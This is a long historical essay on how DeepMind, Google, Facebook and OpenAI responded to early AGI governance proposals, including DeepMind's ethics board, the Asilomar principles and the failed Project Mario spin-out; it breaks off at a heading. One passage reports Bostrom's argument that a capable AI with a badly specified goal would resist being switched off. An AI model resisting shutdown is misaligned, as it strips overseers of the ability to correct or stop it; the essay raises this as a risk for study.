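# How technology companies received early proposals for governing advanced AI

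## Who proposed rules for advanced AI, and to whom, 2010–2019

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In the 2010s two young companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, said their goal was to build it. Several of their founders believed AGI could escape human control or give enormous power to whoever owned it. These founders, along with investors, employees and outside allies, proposed ways to keep advanced AI from being run purely for profit or by a single person.

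Some people who proposed rules asked a buyer to accept an oversight board, a body with a formal say over how a company develops or uses AI. Some wanted a spin-out, which turns part of a company into a separate company with its own board. OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory as a nonprofit, and its leaders later added a capped-profit structure, which limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and gives the rest to the nonprofit. People also proposed bans on particular uses, pacts among rivals and state regulation. Many of these ideas reached executives at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, because those companies had the money and the computers that AGI research needed.

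### The companies and their owners

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in November 2010. His co-founders were Shane Legg, a New Zealander he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from school. The company first raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, on terms that included an ethics board. Google was then its only shareholder, and DeepMind could not easily have survived without it. In 2017 DeepMind billed its sister companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million.

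Google reorganised in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, which became the parent of both Google and DeepMind. Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin, ran Alphabet until the end of 2019 and was, in Hodson's words, "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". Page and Brin held special shares that gave them a majority of Alphabet's votes.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its best-known founders were Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher hired away from Google, ran it day to day. The founders had Google in mind from the start. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Altman's first message on the subject, from May 2015, in which he told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would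 therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Nine months later Musk wrote to Brockman that Google's DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress".

Microsoft, under Satya Nadella, first dealt with OpenAI as a supplier. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, in which Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor in 2019.

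Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, controlled a majority of the company's votes. He was more openly dismissive of fears about AI than the other technology chiefs. In April 2016 a New York Times employee sent Musk's office a list of Zuckerberg's recent remarks and asked for a reaction. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, led Facebook's AI laboratory.

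### Why some developers feared their own goal

On Halloween 2009, a year before co-founding the AGI company DeepMind, Legg gave a talk on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of the 43 slides, titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario", listed three assumptions about the state of the world by the early 2020s and drew conclusions from them. Wood (2009), who chaired the meeting, focused on this slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, but conceded that it might be unfair to dwell on a talk's final slide. The advance blurb, which Wood (2009) posted in *Machine super intelligence*, was more upbeat. In it, Legg asked what had become of the field's original ambition to create an intelligent machine.

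A small circle already knew the argument behind such scenarios. A machine that could improve its own design might do so repeatedly, faster each time, until people could no longer follow or correct it. Futurists called this the Singularity, and some of them welcomed it. The Singularity Summits, a series of conferences that Thiel funded, brought together people who feared AGI and people who wanted to pay for it. At the 2009 summit, Thiel said the greater worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Hodson writes that Hassabis, who spoke at the 2010 summit, had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly for the chance of a minute with Thiel.

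Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal would tend to resist being switched off, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. He also argued that the first project to build such a machine might gain a lead that no rival or government could close. If so, it matters a great deal who owns the project. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals.

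People who worry mainly about who owns advanced AI will want to spread the technology widely, but this may alarm people who worry mainly about the AI itself. Musk publicly argued for OpenAI in 2016 on the grounds that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned him that giving AI away might increase the danger to the world.

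### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, brought the two camps together with the companies at its first conference, held in San Juan from January 2nd to 5th, 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three DeepMind founders on the scientific organising committee, along with Google's research director, Peter Norvig, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, joined a panel on law. The organisers admitted no press and barred participants from sharing each other's statements without permission, so there is no public record of what the executives said to each other about control of AGI.

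Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Daniel Dewey of Oxford wrote the first draft of the open letter that followed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 people had signed by January 11th, and the count later passed 11,000. The list of prominent names in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, LeCun, Norvig, Horvitz and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Scientists from Google, Facebook and Microsoft had signed, but the list does not include Page, Zuckerberg or Nadella, who controlled those companies.

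The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They proposed no limit on any company, so signing committed them to little. DeepMind's founders were among the ten named authors when Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed the text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, as a letter in AI Magazine. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced a $10 million gift from Musk for a worldwide programme of safety research.

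Two years later the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, the Californian conference ground where biologists had debated limits on genetic engineering in 1975. This time the owners came, and *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists participants including Page, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Suleyman, LeCun and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. Musk was also a sponsor. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who later joined OpenAI's board and voted in 2023 to dismiss Altman, also attended.

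The product of the meeting was a list of 23 principles. The organisers had condensed earlier reports into a draft, revised it after surveying the participants, had small groups argue over the wording, and then polled everyone on each version. They kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Most concern privacy, transparency, safety and the like. A few in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on the race to AGI:

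- Teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (principle 5).
- Systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict safety and control measures (principle 22).
- Superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization" (principle 23, which follows Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word).

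More than 800 people had signed by the time GeekWire reported the release, among them Musk, Hassabis and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The 90% threshold doesn't show which principles the companies' participants supported, because the organisers published no individual votes. A participant such as Page could have opposed any given principle. Even supporters had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but called the implied fear of imminent superhuman AI a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Bill Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that the principles are vague, and that unless companies disclose what their systems are for, "the public has to trust technology elites" to interpret them fairly. Hibbard, who had been at Puerto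 Rico and had signed the 2015 letter, saw little in history to justify such trust.

AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers a California legislative resolution that endorses all 23 Asilomar principles. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and places no duty on any company.

The early period had ended by May 2023, when Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but leaders of Meta, formerly Facebook, did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Altman had earlier objected to a call for a six-month halt in training the largest models, saying it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune's *Sam Altman has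 signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported. The same year, the White House obtained voluntary promises from the leading developers, Britain held the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI published formal policies tying safeguards to what their models could do. Company leaders, who before 2023 had mostly been answering their own founders, staff and investors, were now answering governments as well.

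### Four questions to put to a proposal

A veto is the power to stop a decision others want to make. An oversight board may have one, but an advisory panel can only recommend. An independent director, who neither works for the company nor represents its owner, has one vote, and the owner's appointees may outnumber the independent directors.

A power over the release of a particular model, or over sales to an army, takes effect much sooner than a power over "AGI", which can go unused for decades because somebody must first declare that AGI has arrived.

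Much of what companies offered in these years consisted of safety commitments, which are public promises to do or avoid something in order to reduce risk. Such a promise is a credible commitment, one that others can rely on, when the people who made it cannot break it or would lose a lot by doing so. If a company breaks a signed contract, the other party can go to court, but a promise in a blog post usually gives no one grounds to sue. The company's legal form may help a little. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, though in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry sets and enforces its own rules, so the people responsible for enforcing a rule may be the same people who broke it.

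When everyone is on good terms, it is easy to forget to ask who can abolish a panel or rule. A parent company that created a panel can normally dissolve it, and directors who wrote a rule into their own bylaws can often remove it.

The Asilomar principle on racing gives nobody a veto and does not define "corner-cutting". No court or regulator could enforce it, and any signatory could abandon it without saying so.

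Company leaders responded to proposals in one of four ways. They refused some outright. They accepted others only on paper, signing or announcing them without visibly changing how the company worked. They put some into practice but later dropped them, and put a few into practice and kept them. The 2015 letter's call for research was put into practice, since Musk funded grants and the winners presented their work at Asilomar. The principle on racing was accepted only on paper, as far as the record shows.

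Companies can arouse suspicion even when they accept proposals. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethics bodies or principles mainly to improve its image or fend off regulation. When a company asks for regulation, critics worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

### Who tells the story

Nearly everyone who left a detailed account had a stake in the events. The emails between Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever became public because Musk sued OpenAI, which then published more of them on its blog in March and December 2024. They are the best evidence of who proposed what and on which day, because they were written during the negotiations. But the two sides chose much of what the public can read, and some passages remain blacked out. The emails also contain rumours. In December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind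 was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, repeating something he had heard that morning.

The fullest account of DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine*, by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026). Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and also interviewed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever, and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. The drawback of this access is that much of his account of the negotiations with Google rests on what one participant remembered, or chose to tell, years afterwards. After the book came out, Mallaby also appeared on stage with Hassabis in London and called him "the most interesting figure in AI" (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis declined Hodson's repeated requests for an interview, and most of the 25 people who did talk to Hodson were anonymous, so a reader cannot tell which of them had a grievance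 or a reason to flatter.

Charters, blog posts and published principles are reliable evidence of what a company was willing to promise in public, but weaker evidence of its motives. Three days before OpenAI's launch, for example, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs, which described a nonprofit working for humanity as a whole, with no duty to make money. Musk wrote above the draft that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

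## An oversight board as a condition of sale: DeepMind's terms to Google and Facebook

In 2013 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders used the opportunity to ask for an unusual condition of sale, that an independent board, not the new owner, would have the final say on AGI.

A buyer can normally use an acquired company's technology as it likes. An oversight board required by a contract signed as part of the sale removes some of that freedom, because the buyer promises to leave certain decisions to the board, whereas a company can ignore an advisory panel without breaking any such promise.

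When Google bought DeepMind, Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, said a board like this should only point out problems that the makers of AI tools could miss, according to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*. Suleyman later helped Google set up an advisory panel with nine outside members. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that these members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what Google DeepMind chose to show them. A board with a veto would need the same information, because its members can't block a project they don't know about.

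### How Google and Facebook came to bid

Musk may have drawn Page's attention to DeepMind. He met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to the SpaceX factory, where Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats to humanity, next to world war and asteroids. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, writes that Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it and described the company to Page a few weeks later. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the period, give more weight to a demonstration, writing that Page wanted the company after seeing its software play Atari games. Three people familiar with the matter told them that Facebook was also pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012.

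Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Late in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Metz and colleagues say that Hassabis, seeing what the big companies would pay for researchers, decided he had to sell. Hodson says he didn't need to, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Both may be right, since DeepMind could have had plenty of cash and still been unable to match Google's offers to its best people.

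Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted on a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and on an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Mallaby writes that they wanted the board to have the final say on deployment, which goes well beyond ordinary oversight. He also writes that Suleyman bluffed about having billionaire backers. If Google believed him, it had to consider that DeepMind could reject every bidder and continue on its own.

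At the end of the year, Musk, who had heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind, tried unsuccessfully with his friend Luke Nosek to raise the money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry".

It is less clear why Hassabis turned Musk down. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* notes that Mallaby says little about this, and that other sources conflict on whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy. The reviewer thinks Hassabis based his decision mainly on computing power, which Google could credibly promise. It looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel. If the reviewer is right, governance determined the choice of Google over Facebook but not the decision to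 give up independence.

### Facebook's refusal and Google's consent

Mallaby writes that Amin Zoufonoun, who negotiated for Facebook, offered more money and brushed governance aside. Metz and colleagues similarly report that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did and would not agree to their conditions. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder and an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's bid "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms" and DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn added that he had not been privy to the details of the talks.

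DeepMind's founders probably accepted less money for themselves to get the oversight board. That is some evidence that they were serious about wanting it, and better evidence than anything they said later in interviews.

Facebook's negotiators never publicly explained their refusal, but Zuckerberg's later remarks suggest a reason. In 2016 he called fears of AI "hysterical", and someone with that view had little reason to accept a safeguard against them. He also had another way to get AI researchers. He hired Yann LeCun to build a laboratory from scratch and flew with him to Lake Tahoe for the same annual conference at which Hinton had held his auction a year before. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's fuller reprint of the New York Times history, reports that Zuckerberg interviewed leading researchers there himself and that Facebook soon offered them millions of dollars in salary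 and stock. A researcher hired alone can ask for a higher salary but is in no position to ask for a board with power over the company's technology.

Don Harrison negotiated for Google. Mallaby reports that Harrison called the loss of control "a huge problem" but accepted it as a condition of getting Hassabis. The trade probably looked tolerable because the board's authority would cover AGI, which did not exist, while Google could put DeepMind's existing researchers and methods to work at once. According to the headline of the article that quoted Lin, DeepMind would work directly with Google's search team.

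DeepMind's leverage came mainly from the fact that Google and Facebook, both rich, wanted the same small group of people and did not want each other to have them. Many of the staff had come for Hassabis and his research programme, so a buyer who drove him away might have lost them too and kept little besides an office lease and some video-game software. It also helped that the founders were willing to take less money and had enough cash to keep talking for a year, as did the bluff, which was their only negotiating trick.

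The founders had most of this leverage in the months before the signing, when Facebook could still bid against Google. After the sale, they could still threaten to leave. Hodson thought this gave them some leverage, since Google would rather have DeepMind's people working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. But a threat to resign is a clumsy way to enforce a contract, because the founders would have to give up the laboratory to protest how Google ran it.

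The public learned of the board from a leak. On January 26th, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), published on the technology news site The Information, reported that Google had agreed to set one up. Google did not confirm this when it announced the purchase.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

For five years, nobody outside the companies knew what Google had agreed to. In 2019, Hodson reported that both sides had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the acquisition. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever created AGI, control of the core technology would pass to a panel called the Ethics Board. The agreement also prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

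All this came from one anonymous person "familiar with the transaction". The same person told Hodson that the arrangement was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another source, close to both companies, said that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions and said only that it had treated ethical oversight as a priority "from the earliest days". DeepMind could easily have denied the account but did not, which is only weak confirmation.

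The Verge also overstated the claim when it summarised Hodson's article in 2021, writing that the board "held ownership" of any AGI that DeepMind created. Hodson had written of control over AGI, and his source did not claim ownership. Ownership would be much stronger than control, because an owner can sell a thing, license it or refuse to let anyone use it.

Even if the source described the contract accurately, its force depends on clauses that neither company has published:

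- Who decides that a system is AGI? If Google's executives do, they can postpone the board's authority for as long as they like. If the founders do, they can invoke it early.
- Who appoints and removes the members? Three founders on a board of five would be in charge of it. Three on a board of eleven would not.
- Who can amend or end the agreement? Two parties to a contract can usually change it by consent, and once the sale had closed, one of the two parties owned the other.
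- Who can sue? DeepMind could in theory take Google to court, but a sole shareholder can ordinarily replace its subsidiary's directors, including any who vote to sue. The founders would be safer if they had signed in their own names, or if some outside body had a right to enforce the terms.

Good barristers would have seen these problems and may have solved them. Having the founders on the board protected them against Google, which seems to have been the purpose, but it did little for anyone worried about DeepMind itself, because the people building AGI would have helped judge whether it was safe to use.

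### One meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's ethics board met on August 14th, 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, represented Google. ABS News Service also names DeepMind's founders, Musk, Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, as attending.

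The founders told the meeting that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to spread disinformation and destroy many jobs, and he thought the public would blame Google. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

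The board never met again. Isaacson also says so, though he calls it a "safety council" that Page had agreed to create with Musk as a member. Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit".

The meeting was a poor trial of a board with power over AGI, because nobody is reported to have put a decision to the members, and so nobody learned whether Google would have obeyed them. Three of the most powerful people at Google sat on a board that was meant to be independent of Google, and two of the outsiders were investors with interests of their own. Four months later Musk launched OpenAI, with Hoffman among those pledging money. After that, briefing the board on DeepMind's progress would have meant briefing backers of its newest competitor. DeepMind had picked people who understood AGI and were free to disagree with Page, and in 2015 such people were likely to want a laboratory of their own.

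The group that met at SpaceX may not have been the Ethics Board named in the contract. Metz and colleagues describe the meeting as the first of the board that the founders had insisted on when they sold DeepMind, but four years later Hodson's source spoke of a board on which the founders still sat. Google may have quietly replaced the members after the failure at SpaceX. Or the board may have survived only in the contract, with members who had no reason to meet until someone built AGI.

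### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade but had fallen out over AI by the time they sat on the board together. In the best-known story about the break, Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, because Musk objected to machines replacing people.

Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Mallaby also gives 2013, but puts the party in Tarrytown, New York. Metz and colleagues, in the New York Times, place it in Napa in July 2015, during a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, with the two men beside a firepit and some of the thirty-odd guests drawing closer to listen. Business Insider noticed the two-year gap between Isaacson's account and the Times's. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk spoke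 of a meeting in 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026.

If Musk and Page quarrelled in 2013, that would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale, and it would make Page's decision to give him a seat on the board rather generous. If they quarrelled in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale and only weeks before the meeting at SpaceX, that could explain the founding of OpenAI but not Musk's rival bid. The two friends often argued about AI, so they may have had the same quarrel twice.

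Accounts also differ on what Page argued. In the New York Times version, he predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. In Isaacson's, he asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution and a conscious machine would be worth as much as a conscious person. Musk gave the starkest version in court, testifying that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, 2026).

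Most of this account comes from Musk. Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who had been at the 2015 party, so an argument probably took place there, but they do not say which details the guests confirmed, and they quote no recollection from Page. Musk also had a large stake in the story by 2026, when he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft on the ground that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. He told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" after Musk lost a struggle for power.

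Musk has also given a cause other than the insult for his break with Page. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But in court Musk said that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) likewise treats the hiring as the real end of the friendship. Losing a prized scientist to a friend is a more ordinary grievance than a disagreement about humanity's future, and it can be explained without a special theory of Page's values.

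If Page held anything like the views Musk reports, though, a contract that referred AGI to an ethics board did not settle the hardest question, which was what counted as harm. The members would have had to agree on an answer, and Page, one of the most powerful people involved, may not have considered the replacement of humanity a clear example.

### Years of secrecy, then a council of executives

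Google was slow to fill the board. Months after the sale, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, a piece on a 2014 MIT Technology Review profile, described the work as still in progress. At a press conference in January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He said the board was internal, its business was confidential, and its main purpose for the time being was to educate its own members.

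That was five months after the meeting at SpaceX, and the answer is hard to reconcile with a board that never met again. A few months later, in an article excerpted by the blogger pbokelly (2016) in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis described the board's members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said their names would probably come out "shortly". He added that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments. He was also trying to convene an outside board that several companies would share. Later that year DeepMind joined an industry partnership on AI, which Suleyman said would complement the internal board, not replace it.

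By January 2017, three years after the sale, DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed, and would not confirm that it had formally met. A spokesperson told The Guardian that outside experts needed a lot of time to get up to speed. Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had already published the names of all six members of its ethics board.

Nick Bostrom defended the board's silence, telling The Guardian that it was there for long-term questions, so doing the job well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He added that he could think of no other small group that had got a large buyer to accept such a mechanism. He had a point about its novelty, but a board can keep its deliberations secret and still name its members. Without the names, outsiders could not judge whether the members were independent of Google or find out whether they had resigned.

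In 2021 Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's long effort to win more independence from Google had ended. She wrote that a body "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. From her remarks, The Verge identified the body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Her report did not mention the status of the original Ethics Board, so the 2014 agreement may still be in force, including its terms on AGI. But Google's own executives would review everything DeepMind made before AGI, although the founders had sold the company on the understanding that someone else would review at least the AGI itself.

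Suleyman told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build in outside oversight, and that it had been painful. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said, though he thought Google fairly well-intentioned. Hassabis, by contrast, told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that nobody would have to rely on anyone else's good will, but had later put his energy into building trust with Google so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up.

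Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google sold AI to the Pentagon without the limits he had sought. He thinks the seat at the table was worth very little. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he calls the company's experiment in governance a failure and asks for "binding contracts, independent auditors, and review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved". He writes as a former employee who lost an internal fight, and Hassabis may have prevented worse things in private. According to Hodson, DeepMind's founders did get a binding contract in 2014. They got no auditor, and since neither company has published the terms, only insiders can know whether Google could dissolve the board.

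## A separate company with independent directors: DeepMind's talks with Google, 2015–2021

The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement covered AGI, so until somebody built AGI, Google could run DeepMind much as it ran any other subsidiary. DeepMind's founders tried to change that from 2015 to 2021. They wanted a spin-out with outsiders on its board, where Alphabet would not have a majority. The effort became known as Project Mario. Most of the detail comes from Mallaby, and there is much less information about Google's side.

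### Nine seats, five votes

The founders proposed a board of nine. DeepMind and Alphabet would each fill three seats, and independent directors would have the other three. If all nine voted, a majority would take five votes, so for either side to outvote the other, its three members would have to vote together and win over two of the independents.

The independents would settle every question on which the two companies disagreed, so even a slight leaning among them would have a large effect. Suppose each independent decides separately and sides with DeepMind with probability *p*. DeepMind then wins with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the chance that at least two of the three agree with it. This is 50% at *p* = 0.5, about 65% at 0.6, and about 90% at 0.8. Both companies therefore had good reason to care who chose the independents and who could replace them.

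If one independent seat were empty, each side would need both remaining independents for a majority, and the board would tie 4–4 if those two disagreed. A tie would block a new system if releases needed the board's approval, but would let it through if the board had to vote to stop it.

DeepMind stood to gain a great deal, though its founders would not have been in charge. They may have dominated the Ethics Board, but on a board of nine they would have lost any argument in which they could not persuade two outsiders. Their willingness to accept this fits their reported reason for seeking independence. People familiar with the plans told Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal that the founders thought powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarizes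 her article.

The same division of votes was also a risk for Alphabet, which owned all of DeepMind and could settle any question by itself. With three votes in nine, it could lose 6–3 over technology it had paid for, and the independent directors who voted against it would lose nothing if Google's business suffered. Google's experience with outsiders had also been discouraging. Two guests at the SpaceX meeting had gone on to back a rival laboratory, and Brin objected to letting outsiders in, as DeepMind had done with the panel that reviewed its health business.

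If Alphabet remained the sole shareholder, it could dismiss directors who had outvoted it, unless a separate contract prevented this. The founders therefore also had to change who owned the company to make the nine board seats secure.

### Project Mario

Separation seemed plausible at first. Google had just reorganised under Alphabet, which offered DeepMind more independence within the group. The talks produced a term sheet in 2016, though either side could still withdraw.

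Sundar Pichai, who ran Google while Page ran Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google's products. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book describes significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer considers Pichai a bit myopic about AI's potential and thinks Google's founders better understood where AI was going, but weren't active enough in the company to offset Pichai's focus on the near term.

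Pichai's objection is consistent with long-term thinking. An executive who thought AI unimportant would have been happy to let DeepMind go. But if search and Android were going to depend on AI, Google could hardly let a board it did not control decide what it was allowed to use. A licence might have solved part of the problem by guaranteeing Google the use of DeepMind's existing work, such as the research that helped to improve battery life on Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centres. It would have been much harder to write a licence for discoveries nobody had made yet, or to get scientists at a separate company to work on Google's problems when they preferred their own.

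The founders also planned to leave Google and raise $5 billion, and Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Hoffman was a surprising ally, because he had helped to fund OpenAI only months after hearing DeepMind's plans at SpaceX. In a passage the reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis.

DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, and at that rate $5 billion would have lasted seven and a half years. But its revenue came from its sister companies at Alphabet, and its computing power came from Google. An independent DeepMind might have lost that revenue and would have had to pay the market price for computing power, so the money might have run out sooner.

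In practice, the founders were threatening to leave with DeepMind's staff. They could not take the company itself, because Google owned it. Even if the 2014 agreement protected DeepMind's intellectual property from Google, as Hodson's source said, it did not give the founders a right to take that property with them. They had been able to make a vaguer threat of this kind since the sale, and Hoffman's pledge made it more believable.

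In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to turn it into a "global interest company", which is not a category in British law. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that British charities and clubs often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. Because there are no shares, nobody can buy the company outright or quietly build up a controlling stake by acquiring them.

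This would have dealt with the danger that Alphabet, as sole shareholder, might sack the board. But the members of such a company can also remove directors and change its rules, so the board's independence would still have depended on who the members were. If Alphabet had been the only member, it would have had almost as much power over the board as before.

A second term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, three times what the founders had planned to raise elsewhere. This average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, and it would have spared Hassabis the fundraising he disliked. It would also have made the new company dependent on Google. A funder that can withhold next year's money has considerable influence even when it is outvoted 6–3, so the founders would have needed a binding contract for the payments as well as for the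 board seats.

They got neither, because the deal collapsed. Olson reported that DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Google had rejected a nonprofit legal structure, saying it made no sense given how much money Google had put in. That is a weaker reason for keeping control than Pichai's, because Google could have asked for its money back over time, or for a share of future profits, but could not so easily have replaced a supplier of the technology its products ran on.

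A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The statement confirms that the two sides discussed a new structure but does not mention the plan to leave the group.

Delay suited Google because DeepMind's annual loss rose by about 70% between 2017 and 2019, which increased the amount of money the founders would have needed to leave. The reviewer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount Anthropic had raised at $141 billion. But investors became much keener on AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2017 Hassabis had one large pledge, for a fifth of what he needed, and a wealthy owner that was still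 willing to negotiate, so staying was a reasonable choice given what he knew.

### Hassabis's case against structures

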